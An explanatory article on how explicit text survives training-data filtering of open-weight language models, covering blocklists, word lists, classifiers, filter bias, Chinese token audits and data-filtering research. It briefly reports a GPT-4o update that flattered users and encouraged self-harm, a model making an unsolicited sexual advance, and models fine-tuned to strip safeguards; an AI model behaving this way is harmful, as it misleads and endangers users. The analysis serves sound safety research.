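# Residual explicit content in filtered open-weight language models and its appearance in unrelated tasks

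## What residual and off-topic explicit output are

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools all produce their replies this way. An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. Developers of these models take most of their training text from the web, which contains a lot of pornography. They commonly try to remove explicit content before training, and many also train the finished model not to write it. Explicit content here means text that graphically describes sexual acts or advertises pornography, and excludes medical and educational text about sex.

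Residual explicit content is the explicit text that remains in a dataset after filtering, or the ability to write such text that remains in a model. Off-topic explicit output is explicit content in a single reply to a request that did not call for it. A model can have a lot of residual explicit content and still almost never produce off-topic explicit output.

### Collecting and filtering the text

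Few developers publish what they trained on, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models together with their data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots were taken between 2013 and the end of 2024.

A data filter is a rule or classifier that removes documents before training. One of the kinds that take the least computation checks only a page's address and drops the page if the address contains a banned word or part of a word. Because it doesn't check the text, an explicit story on a general-purpose site passes. In Olmo 3, this kind of filter targeted spam and adult sites and removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. Rules about length, odd symbols, repetition and language removed far more and left 38.7 billion, and removing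 duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion.

Ettinger and colleagues next sorted the surviving documents into 24 topics, one of which is "Adult Content". The topics come from a general scheme for web pages, so the label alone does not show how many adult pages were left. Nor would a count of labelled pages settle it, because on a test sample the sorting program found only 57.5% of the pages that belonged under that heading. (The share of explicit items that a filter or classifier catches is its recall.)

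Other data filters do examine the text. *Mangosteen* (2025) describes a Thai text collection whose builders trained separate classifiers for adult pages and for gambling pages. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a filter that scores documents for toxicity in nine languages and drops the worst 5% in each. The labels behind that classifier covered bias against groups of people, and violence and abuse. The developers added labels for sexuality-related toxicity only for Chinese, so a graphic but affectionate love scene might well score low for toxicity. The family's current release uses the same text filters, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

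### The vocabulary and next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole phrase. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, which had 131,072 entries in the first Apertus models. Developers usually build this list by adding sequences of characters that occur often enough in a sample of text. A phrase that spam pages repeat very often can therefore become a token, known as a polluted token. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) documents Chinese polluted tokens in the vocabularies of OpenAI's GPT models and traces them to pornography and online gambling sites.

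Pretraining begins once the vocabulary is fixed. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a large text collection. Given the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on the", the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. With invented figures, "stove" might get 70%, "table" 10%, "hob" 8%, "counter" 5% and "fire" 3%. The remaining 4% is spread over the other 131,000 or so entries, including "parliament" and the opening word of every advertisement in the training text.

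None of those shares is exactly zero, for a mathematical reason. The model first computes a score $z_v$ for each entry $v$ and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and $e^{z}$ is positive for any score, so every token has a nonzero probability. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty of $-\ln P$ for that token. If the page continued with "stove", the penalty is 0.36. If it continued with a word to which the model gave a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty would be 13.8. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues did this over 5.93 trillion tokens for the smaller of the two Olmo 3 models. Explicit pages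 in the collection are treated like any others, so training on them raises the probability of explicit continuations in similar contexts.

To write a reply, the software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can be set to always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or to draw one at random according to the probabilities, usually with some adjustment. For some of their tests, Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p to 0.95, which limits the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. In the kettle example, top-p alone would leave five candidates and exclude "parliament".

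Without such a limit, small probabilities add up. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a stray phrase (again an invented figure). About one in a thousand replies of 1,000 tokens would then contain a stray phrase, and a service that sends a million such replies a day would produce around a thousand stray phrases daily.

A developer can make it impossible for a model to produce a particular token. Apertus 1.5 accepts images and sound as tokens but answers only in text, so Xu and colleagues deleted the image and audio tokens from the output side of the released models. This worked because text replies don't need those tokens. The same method can't prevent explicit prose, because it consists mostly of ordinary words that a working model needs.

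### Fine-tuning and output filters

The model after pretraining is called the base model. It continues documents, so when given a question it may well answer, but it may also add five more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. Fine-tuning, which is later training on smaller, chosen data or on rewards, turns it into an assistant.

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of its pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which copied most of the Olmo 3 procedure, suggests what those tokens contain. The researchers first trained on 2.1 million example conversations from chat, mathematics, programming and other fields. They then used 150,000 pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected, to make the accepted reply more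 probable relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 went through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training strengthens those that earn a reward, for instance for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A developer who wants the model to decline explicit requests can include examples of declining in the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining and fine-tuning are not sharply separated. Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between them, and its data already included instructions with answers.

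Data filters and fine-tuning both affect the model itself. A data filter removes material before training, and anything it misses stays in the training data. Fine-tuning then shifts the probabilities of the trained model's replies, most reliably in situations that resemble the fine-tuning examples. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or reply while the model is in use and blocks what it recognises. It can catch a stray pornographic phrase whatever the cause, but it does not change the model.

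### What changes when the weights are released

Xu and colleagues released the Apertus 1.5 models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, where anyone may download them after agreeing to an acceptable-use policy. The agreement is recorded, but nothing technical enforces it once the files are on the user's machine.

A company that runs its model only on its own servers can filter the output every user sees, watch for misuse and change the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer loses by releasing the weights. The weights don't include an output filter, and if the developer publishes one alongside them, whoever runs the model can leave it out. That person also chooses the sampling settings and standing instructions, and can fine-tune the model further. Casper and colleagues count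 thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer cannot centrally monitor what any of these copies produce.

No one can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of its closed-weight GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, because old copies stay in use even after a developer publishes a corrected one. Casper and colleagues report that this model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

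The model's name is therefore not enough to interpret a report of off-topic explicit output. The same name can refer to the original weights with an output filter, the original weights without one at an unusual temperature, or a copy that someone else altered. But outsiders can run the original themselves and check. They can also search the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3, while for a model that is only open-weight they have the parameters and the vocabulary and must infer the rest.

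### Three cases that reports mix up

"The model writes porn" can describe quite different events.

When a user asks for an erotic story and the model writes one, the output shows residual explicit content, since the model can produce explicit text, but it is on topic. The same is true when a user pastes in an explicit passage and asks for a translation. Whether the model should comply with these requests is a policy question.

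**A sexual reply to an innocent request.** The model understands the question, often answers it, and then turns the conversation sexual. The sexual part is fluent and addresses the user. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which a model called Inkling gave good advice on cleaning grout, then made an unsolicited advance that was suggestive but not graphic.

A **stray phrase** is a few words from a pornography or gambling page that appear in the middle of unrelated output, such as computer code, and are not addressed to anyone. Gambling slogans are not sexual, but they are included here because they reach the output by the same route and because researchers who study polluted tokens count the two kinds together.

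Off-topic explicit output includes sexual replies to innocent requests and stray explicit phrases, but not explicit text that the user requested. Confusing these three kinds of output leads to bad inferences. A model that declines every request for erotica may still emit stray phrases, which tests based on such requests aren't designed to detect. A stray phrase is also poor evidence that a model can write a coherent explicit scene, since a single polluted token can contain the whole phrase. In borderline cases, such as a graphic scene written in response to a request for a romantic one, careful readers could disagree about whether the request called for explicit content.

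### Why developers filter, and why some people object

The legal reason is strongest where minors are involved. Many countries restrict the supply of pornography to children, and some, including Canada, criminalize written child sexual abuse material as well as images. A developer who releases weights worldwide cannot check a user's age or country.

Child protection is also a reason for concern, apart from any law. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That evidence concerns images rather than text, but it shows what some people do with a model when nobody supervises its use. Xu and colleagues made sexual abuse, including child sexual abuse, a category in their manual tests before release.

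Business customers, such as a bank or school that builds a help desk on an open-weight model, want no sexual replies at all, but they inherit whatever faults the model has. Chowdhury and colleagues offer their catalogue of odd replies to developers for this reason.

By contrast, adults who want explicit text and may lawfully read it argue that people who run a model on their own computers should decide what it writes, as they do with a word processor. Novelists add that sex is part of ordinary fiction, and that a model that avoids it is of little help with a romance or a story about abuse.

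Another objection is that crude filters also remove sex education, medical advice and writing by sexual minorities, because these share much of their vocabulary with pornography. Casper and colleagues, who favour careful filtering, list biased moderation and damage to data quality among its known difficulties. They also point out that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, which a program that scores isolated documents mostly cannot detect.

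## How explicit text survives the filtering of training data

A data filter misses some explicit documents and removes some harmless ones. Its recall is the share of explicit documents it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it removes. Even when both rates look good, a lot of explicit text can remain in the collection.

In an example with invented figures, a developer filters one trillion tokens of web text, of which 20 billion (2%) are explicit and 980 billion are harmless. The filter removes 95% of the explicit tokens and mistakenly removes 1% of the harmless ones. This eliminates 19 billion explicit tokens and 9.8 billion harmless tokens. The developer keeps 971.2 billion tokens, of which 1 billion, or about 0.1%, are explicit. Although that share is small, a billion tokens would fill roughly 7,700 novels of 130,000 tokens each.

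If $p$ is the explicit share before filtering, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{explicit share after filtering} = \frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

The result depends on $p$ as well as on the filter. If the same filter is applied to a trillion tokens that are 60% explicit, 30 billion explicit tokens remain, or 7% of what the developer keeps. So a filter that does well on English can leave much more explicit text in a language whose web pages contain more pornography, even if it is equally accurate in both. The formula doesn't give the share of removed text that was harmless. In the 2% example it was about a third, because the filter processed 49 times as much harmless text as explicit text.

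A starting share of 2% is probably somewhat high for English. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that harmful pages make up 2.1% to 4.1% of large web collections, and sexual pages are only one of the five kinds of harm they counted.

### Lists of blocked sites

A filter can search page addresses for banned words, as Olmo 3's developers did, and can also check each address against a list of known pornographic sites.

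Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, used the UT1 blocklist to label pages in OSCAR, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl. Schools use UT1 to control internet access. People and programs add to it two or three times a week, and its adult section held about 3.7 million entries. The OSCAR team did not delete the labeled pages, so whoever trains on the collection decides whether to keep them.

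The list matched only 32,870 of about 52 million French documents, or 0.06%. Abadji and colleagues read the first 100 labelled documents and found that 77 were explicit. Of the other 23, two came from LGBTQI+ websites, and most were on sites that did not belong on the list. The team guesses that those addresses used to host pornography but have since changed owners. They also found educational pages about sex among the labelled documents. A single website, tetu.com, which belongs to a French gay magazine, accounted for 1,063 documents, or 3.2% of all labelled documents.

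Reading labelled pages shows how often the list flags a page wrongly, but not how much it misses. Abadji and colleagues suspected that it missed a lot, since earlier researchers had found a larger share of adult content in a previous version of OSCAR. One would expect this from a list of addresses, because new sites aren't on it yet.

### Lists of blocked words

Filtering by word list examines the text itself. The best-documented case is C4, an English collection made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its builders deleted every document that contained any entry from a public list called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which includes the word "sex", was originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where a needless deletion matters little.

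Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the word-list filter to see what the list had removed. The filter had reduced the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and surviving ones about 430. One listed word is enough to delete a whole document, and a long document has more chances to contain one, so the filter probably removes a larger share of long texts than short ones, whatever they are about.

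To find out what the deleted text was about, Dodge and colleagues used a program to group 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The 31% is a rough figure because the labels describe whole clusters rather than individual documents, but only a very large error would make the list look precise.

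Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear in deleted documents than words for racial and ethnic groups. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Based on a program's estimates of dialect, the list removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to build web collections.

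In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran the same list and three other filters over sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender).

These numbers come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Among those sentences, the ones about transgender people were about 1.6 times as likely as the ones about cisgender people to be flagged by the sexual word list. The numbers don't mean that the list would remove half of all sentences about cisgender people. The bias depends on which words a list contains. A list of slurs in the same comparison flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it contains no vocabulary specific to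 transgender people.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so this figure doesn't apply to filtered text in general. One sentence the students would have kept was a piece of music criticism, with nothing graphic in it, about a Black woman of the early 1970s singing about sexual gratification.

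Word lists also miss explicit text because writers can avoid the listed words. Dodge and colleagues give innuendo as an example, and Chinese spam offers plainer ones. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* explains that the phrase for "green grass" is also the name of a well-known pornographic app, and that each character in a common word for a pornographic film is harmless by itself ("wool" and "film"). A list that blocks "green grass" removes gardening pages along with the app's advertisements, while an English list removes neither.

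### Classifiers and their thresholds

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples. It gives each text a score, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. In principle, it can use context to tell a clinic's advice page from an advertisement for pornography, although both contain the same words.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers avoid the worst over-flagging by word lists. In the comparison by Stranisci and colleagues, the C4 word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a general toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% and a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4%. Some regional groups in this study had as few as 50 sentences, so a few odd pages could explain the word list's extreme figure, though the gap is very large. The classifiers' lower rates are an improvement only if the sentences they left unflagged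 were harmless.

The most detailed recent figures for sexual content come from Mendu and colleagues. They wanted a filter that would keep pages *about* a harmful subject and remove pages that promote it, so they sorted text into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". Clinical advice on sexual health is topical. A pornography site is toxic. They built the filter in stages:

1. Two specialists labelled 491 web pages by hand. Of these, 40 were topical and 41 toxic under the sexual heading.
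2. The team wrote a long prompt that told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, how to label pages, and adjusted it until the results were good. For toxic sexual pages, its recall was 87% and its precision 89%. (Precision is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category.)
3. GPT-4o with this prompt labelled 3 million pages. A selection of them served to train and test a much smaller model, HarmFormer, that is cheap enough to run on a whole web collection.

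HarmFormer had 88% recall and 92% precision for toxic sexual pages. The test set was labelled by GPT-4o, so these figures measure how closely HarmFormer matches GPT-4o rather than human judgement. If HarmFormer flagged 88% of the explicit pages that GPT-4o flags and none that GPT-4o misses, its recall against the specialists' labels would be about 77%. The true figure could be higher, because HarmFormer may correctly flag some pages that GPT-4o misses, but GPT-4o's labels can't be used to measure this.

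The precision also needs careful interpretation because the team's data contains a smaller proportion of safe pages than the web does. This makes sense for training but leaves fewer chances for false alarms. The filter in the invented example above, with its false-positive rate of 1%, would have a precision of only 66% on text that is 2% explicit.

In the hypothetical trillion-token collection, a filter with 88% recall leaves 2.4 billion explicit tokens, while one with 95% recall leaves 1 billion.

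How well a classifier works also depends on details that short descriptions often omit, such as the underlying model and the training labels. When Mendu and colleagues gave the prompt written for GPT-4o to other models, recall for toxic pages of all kinds fell from 79% to 55% with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 23% with its open-weight Gemma 2. An existing hate-speech classifier caught 29% of the toxic pages before training on the new labels and 78% after. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported on something harmful. The researchers attributed this partly to GPT-4o, which had confused the same pages when it made the labels.

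A lower classifier threshold removes more explicit text but also more harmless text, and no setting avoids this tradeoff. Some developers set the threshold to remove a fixed share of documents, such as 5% in the Apertus filter, regardless of how many are explicit. If 60% of the documents in a language were explicit, even a perfect classifier would remove only 5 of every 100, leaving 55 explicit documents among the remaining 95.

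Running several filters in a row helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated, because real filters tend to miss the same things. Two filters that each catch 95% and make unrelated mistakes would together leave only 50 million of the 20 billion explicit tokens in the example. Stranisci and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of their filters and ran them through Qwen3Guard, a safety model from Alibaba. Sexual content made up 19.7% of what it marked as unsafe or doubtful. Based on the range of totals the researchers report, that is between about 770 and 2,100 sentences, or less than 1% of all those tested. Qwen3Guard also makes mistakes, and a sentence it marks as sexual need not be graphic. Still, these sentences had all passed a word list written specifically for sexual vocabulary, which was one of the four filters.

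### Spam around a clean article

All of these methods have trouble with documents that are only partly bad. The 2025 paper on Chinese tokens describes an example from mC4, a multilingual relative of C4. The document is a Chinese news page collected in October 2019. Most of its text is ordinary, but the beginning and end are packed with gambling spam, and the name of one online lottery game appears 67 times. Pornographic spam could appear in the same places.

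A blocklist of gambling sites would miss a lottery page if nobody had reported its address. According to Abadji and colleagues, mC4's builders used a word list from the same public project as C4's. That list targets obscene and sexual words, so it would not catch the name of a lottery game.

A classifier that gives a whole page one score can miss spam on a page that is mostly a harmless article, because the article dilutes it. Suppose the spam makes up 15% of the page and would score 0.95 by itself, while the article would score 0.02. A classifier that in effect averages over the words, as some of the fastest ones do, gives the page about 0.16. If the threshold for removal is 0.5, the page stays in the training data with its spam. An explicit chapter in an otherwise clean novel can get through in the same way. Many classifiers also process only a limited amount of text at a time. HarmFormer's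 limit is 1,024 tokens, so it doesn't process the end of a longer page unless someone splits the page into pieces.

Scoring a page in pieces makes it harder to miss a bad paragraph in an otherwise clean article. Mendu and colleagues did this when they tested Perspective API, a service that scores the toxicity of text. They split each page into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score of any piece. This method raises more false alarms on long pages. If each piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a page of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of at least one. Splitting also doesn't help with harms that the scorer doesn't recognise, and Perspective API still caught only 51% of the toxic pages.

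A filter can instead delete only the bad passage and keep the rest of the page. OSCAR's builders do something like this for menus and copyright notices by removing runs of short lines from the top and bottom of each document. This would also remove spam written in short lines there. But Abadji and colleagues point out that one long line at the top and another at the bottom would defeat the rule. Spam with all its slogans run together into a single paragraph also gets past it.

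Ordinary pages with explicit spam attached may contribute more to off-topic explicit output than their share of the data suggests. Like pages on pornography sites, they train a model to follow explicit phrases with other explicit phrases, but a news article with spam attached also makes the model slightly more likely to follow news with spam.

### An audit of Chinese training data

Most of the measurements so far concern English, or French in the case of the OSCAR labels. Spam and pornography are a much bigger problem on the Chinese-language web. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured what is left of them in the collections that developers use, covering 11 open collections and six snapshots of Common Crawl.

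Reading terabytes of text would take months, so they used a shortcut in four steps:

1. They read documents from the start of a collection and stopped when the sample was big enough, usually at 0.2% to 2% of the whole.
2. They built a token vocabulary from the sample with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text into longer ones, so that common spam phrases show up as polluted tokens. The researchers didn't have to guess these phrases in advance, as they would have with a word list.
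3. A language model sorted each token into one of six categories (normal, adult, gambling, gaming, video or anomalous), with the results of a web search for the token as evidence. On tokens that experts had labelled, it was right 97.3% of the time.
4. They added up how often the tokens in each category occurred.

The sampling seems sound, at least for Common Crawl. A 0.25% sample gave category shares within about 4%, in relative terms, of those from the full count, and ran 148 times faster. Reading from the start gave nearly the same results as random sampling, also on Common Crawl. If another collection's files are sorted, for example by site, its beginning may not represent the rest.

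The results, in percent, with "all polluted" covering every category except normal:

| Collection | Adult | Gambling | All polluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 76.10 | 0.56 | 83.38 |
| mC4 | 0.31 | 23.17 | 25.41 |
| HPLT | 1.95 | 1.61 | 4.95 |
| CulturaX | 0.15 | 2.45 | 3.36 |
| ChineseWebText | 0.05 | 0.22 | 2.35 |
| ROOTS | 0.23 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| WanJuan | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| MAP-CC | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
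| SkyPile | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| CCI3 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| WuDao | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these percentages are not shares of all text or of documents. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so ordinary writing adds relatively few tokens to the count, while spam, which consists of long fixed phrases, adds many. The 76.10% for OSCAR therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of its Chinese pages are pornographic. The percentages are useful for comparing collections but are poor measures of absolute amounts.

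The method also detects pornographic advertising better than explicit stories. The tokens in its adult category are video-site slogans, performers' names, stock phrases such as "Asian premium content" and the like, so an explicit story told in ordinary words would hardly register. A low adult share therefore shows that little pornographic advertising is left, but other explicit text may remain.

The mC4 row shows how much the choice of tokens matters. In the 2026 audit, 25.41% of mC4's tokens are polluted. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, estimated that 3.13% of mC4's Chinese text was polluted, and a manual check of the tokens gave 2.14%. The figures probably differ because the 2026 one is a share of long tokens only, while the 2025 ones are shares of all Chinese tokens, weighted by length. Both could be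 right if long tokens make up roughly 8% to 12% of mC4's Chinese text, which is believable. The match needn't be exact, since the two studies also used different samples and vocabularies. Nearly all of the 25.41% is gambling, and the adult share is 0.31%. The 2025 headline figure isn't about pornography either.

OSCAR and mC4 both come from Common Crawl, but OSCAR contains many pornographic phrases and mC4 many gambling phrases. Their filters may explain part of this difference. mC4's builders deleted pages with obscene words, which would remove much of the pornography but none of the gambling. OSCAR's builders labelled adult pages in the 2022 release but left them in. The audit examined a 2023 release. If that release was designed the same way, the 76.10% figure describes OSCAR before its users have removed any adult pages. The crawls also date from different years, so the filters are unlikely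 to explain all of the difference.

CulturaX's developers merged releases of mC4 and OSCAR, then filtered by URL, cleaned the text and removed duplicates. Adult content made up 0.15% of the resulting dataset. Filtering can evidently remove most pornographic advertising, even from very dirty sources.

ChineseWebText exists in a full version and a cleaner one that contains only pages with a high quality score. The quality filter cut total pollution from 2.35% to 0.50% and gambling content from 0.22% to 0.02%, but the adult share stayed at 0.05%. The score favors text that resembles good writing, and the remaining adult material apparently resembled it closely enough to pass. Developers who rely on quality filters to remove explicit content as a side effect should probably check whether the filters do so.

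The cleaner collections also had many polluted tokens in common. MAP-CC and SkyPile come from different teams, but each contains more than half of the polluted tokens found in the other. Because filters tend to miss the same text, adding a second one removes less than it would if their errors were independent.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 1% of the Chinese text in Common Crawl's February snapshot each year from 2021 to 2026. The adult share went from 24.73% to 54.53%, then 55.86%, 28.01%, 30.53% and finally 68.72%. Gambling fell from 5.31% to 0.21% over the same period, which they connect with a crackdown on gambling sites that target Chinese users. With one snapshot a year, it is hard to tell how much of the swing in adult content reflects changes in the web and how much reflects which sites the crawler visited. Either way, a filter with the same recall leaves far more adult content behind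 in the 2026 snapshot than in the 2024 one.

Recall is also likely to change over time, because the phrases change. On average, 48% of the normal tokens found in either of two consecutive years appear in both, compared with 20% of adult tokens. Phrases also differ between collections. Of 106,671 polluted tokens across the 11 collections, 96.4% occurred in only one, and 252 occurred in eight or more. A list of banned phrases compiled from one collection would miss most of those in another and would need constant updating.

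Zhang and colleagues found 76,404 suspicious tokens in Chinese and 413 when they tried the method on English, but they warn against comparing the two counts, and the difference doesn't show that English collections are cleaner. Chinese is written without spaces, so a whole slogan can become a single token. In English, the tokens are mostly single words like "casino", which don't reveal the slogan they came from.

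### What developers disclose

To work out how much explicit text a model saw in training, an outsider needs either the training data or the three quantities in the formula above (the explicit share before filtering, the filter's recall and its false-positive rate).

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, engineering, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It adds that OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused filters from GPT-4o that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This passage doesn't mention sexual text or give a filtering threshold, an error rate or the amount of data removed.

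That description can be read in several ways. "Harmful content" may include pornography, and OpenAI may have filtered it thoroughly without saying so. The focus on science and code could also have kept most of it out without a special filter. It is also possible that a good deal stayed in. The models' vocabulary contains Chinese polluted tokens, which they share with GPT-4o, but these are poor evidence about what gpt-oss itself trained on. A vocabulary reflects the sample of text used to build it, and OpenAI reused this one from earlier models with a few additions.

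The Apertus developers disclose more, including the method, languages and cut-off of their toxicity filter. Olmo 3's training data is public, so outsiders can read a sample of the text that survived filtering and calculate what share of it is explicit.

Detailed documentation of filtering does not guarantee clean data, however. OSCAR's builders explain which blocklist they used and how often it was wrong, yet the Chinese part of their collection has by far the highest share of adult content in the audit. WanJuan, a Shanghai AI Laboratory collection used to train the lab's InternLM models, has the lowest. Zhang and colleagues' summary of how WanJuan was made describes the filtering only as "safety-oriented filtering". A vague description, such as OpenAI's, is therefore weak evidence that a filter was poor.

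## How much explicit text a model needs in order to write it

The filter in the earlier example caught 95% of the explicit text but still left a billion tokens of it. A model could gain knowledge, skill or a tendency from those tokens. Knowledge of explicit vocabulary lets it define or translate a slang word for a sex act. Skill lets it write a graphic scene that stays coherent for several pages. Tendency is how often it produces explicit text when nobody asked for it.

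Different texts contribute to a model's explicit vocabulary, its tendency to produce explicit text, and its skill at writing explicit scenes. Sex-education pages and slang dictionaries teach vocabulary, and most developers want to keep them. A slogan repeated ten thousand times on spam pages makes the model more likely to produce that slogan but teaches it almost nothing about writing scenes. Erotic novels are the obvious source of that skill. A filter can therefore greatly reduce one of these and barely affect another.

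### What the arithmetic predicts

Suppose that a particular opening begins a share $a$ of explicit documents and a share $b$ of harmless ones, and that explicit documents make up a share $p$ of the collection. A base model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will continue the opening explicitly with probability

$$P(\text{explicit} \mid \text{opening}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

With invented values of $a$ and $b$, this is what happens when a filter lowers $p$ from 2% to 0.1%:

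| Opening | $a$ | $b$ | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about income tax | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| A couple closing a bedroom door | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 9% |
| A graphic sentence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.95% | 99% |

Filtering makes an explicit answer to the tax question about 20 times rarer but hardly changes what the model writes after a graphic sentence. At least in a base model, the tendency to write explicit text unprompted depends on the share of such text in the training data. That share no longer matters much when the user supplies a graphic opening, because the opening already establishes the kind of document.

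The calculation assumes that the model trained on filtered data has learned to write explicit text as well as the other model. Whether it has depends on how many explicit examples remain rather than on their share of the training data, and can't be worked out by arithmetic.

### Removing a scientific subject

The best evidence on what a model fails to learn from filtered data concerns biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, a filter removed documents containing two or more terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. A third had the same filter in the main stage and a gentler one in the final stage, where a classifier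 reviewed the flagged documents and removed 4.96% of all documents in that stage. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that all the models had the same amount of training.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a stricter version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on it, with no visible loss of general knowledge.

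The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant throughout, whereas several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured a similar effect for medicine in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead blanked out individual medical tokens, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

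That gap suggests that the document filter missed many medical fragments in documents about other things, and that the model learned a good deal from them. As an older example, Rathi and Radford mention that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from its English training documents, some of which quoted a French sentence or two.

### Why sex may not behave like biology

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their result extends to every kind of unwanted output. They suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, but not against what they call propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge.

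Skill at explicit writing fits neither description well. A model has to learn it, as it does biology, but thousands of different sentences would work in a sex scene, while a question about a virus has one right answer. Some of Rathi and Radford's models misused medical words, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. An error like that makes a medical answer useless, but a sex scene with muddled anatomy is still explicit, even if it is bad.

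Sexual content is also far more scattered than biothreat research, which appears mostly in technical documents with rare vocabulary. It turns up in literary novels, fan fiction, relationship forums, advice columns, song lyrics and court reports. C4's word list removed about the same share of documents as O'Brien and colleagues' list did, and Dodge and colleagues found that most of the documents C4's list removed were mainly about other things. A developer who keeps health advice and romance keeps the vocabulary, the characters and the scenes leading up to sex, which leaves the model fairly little to infer.

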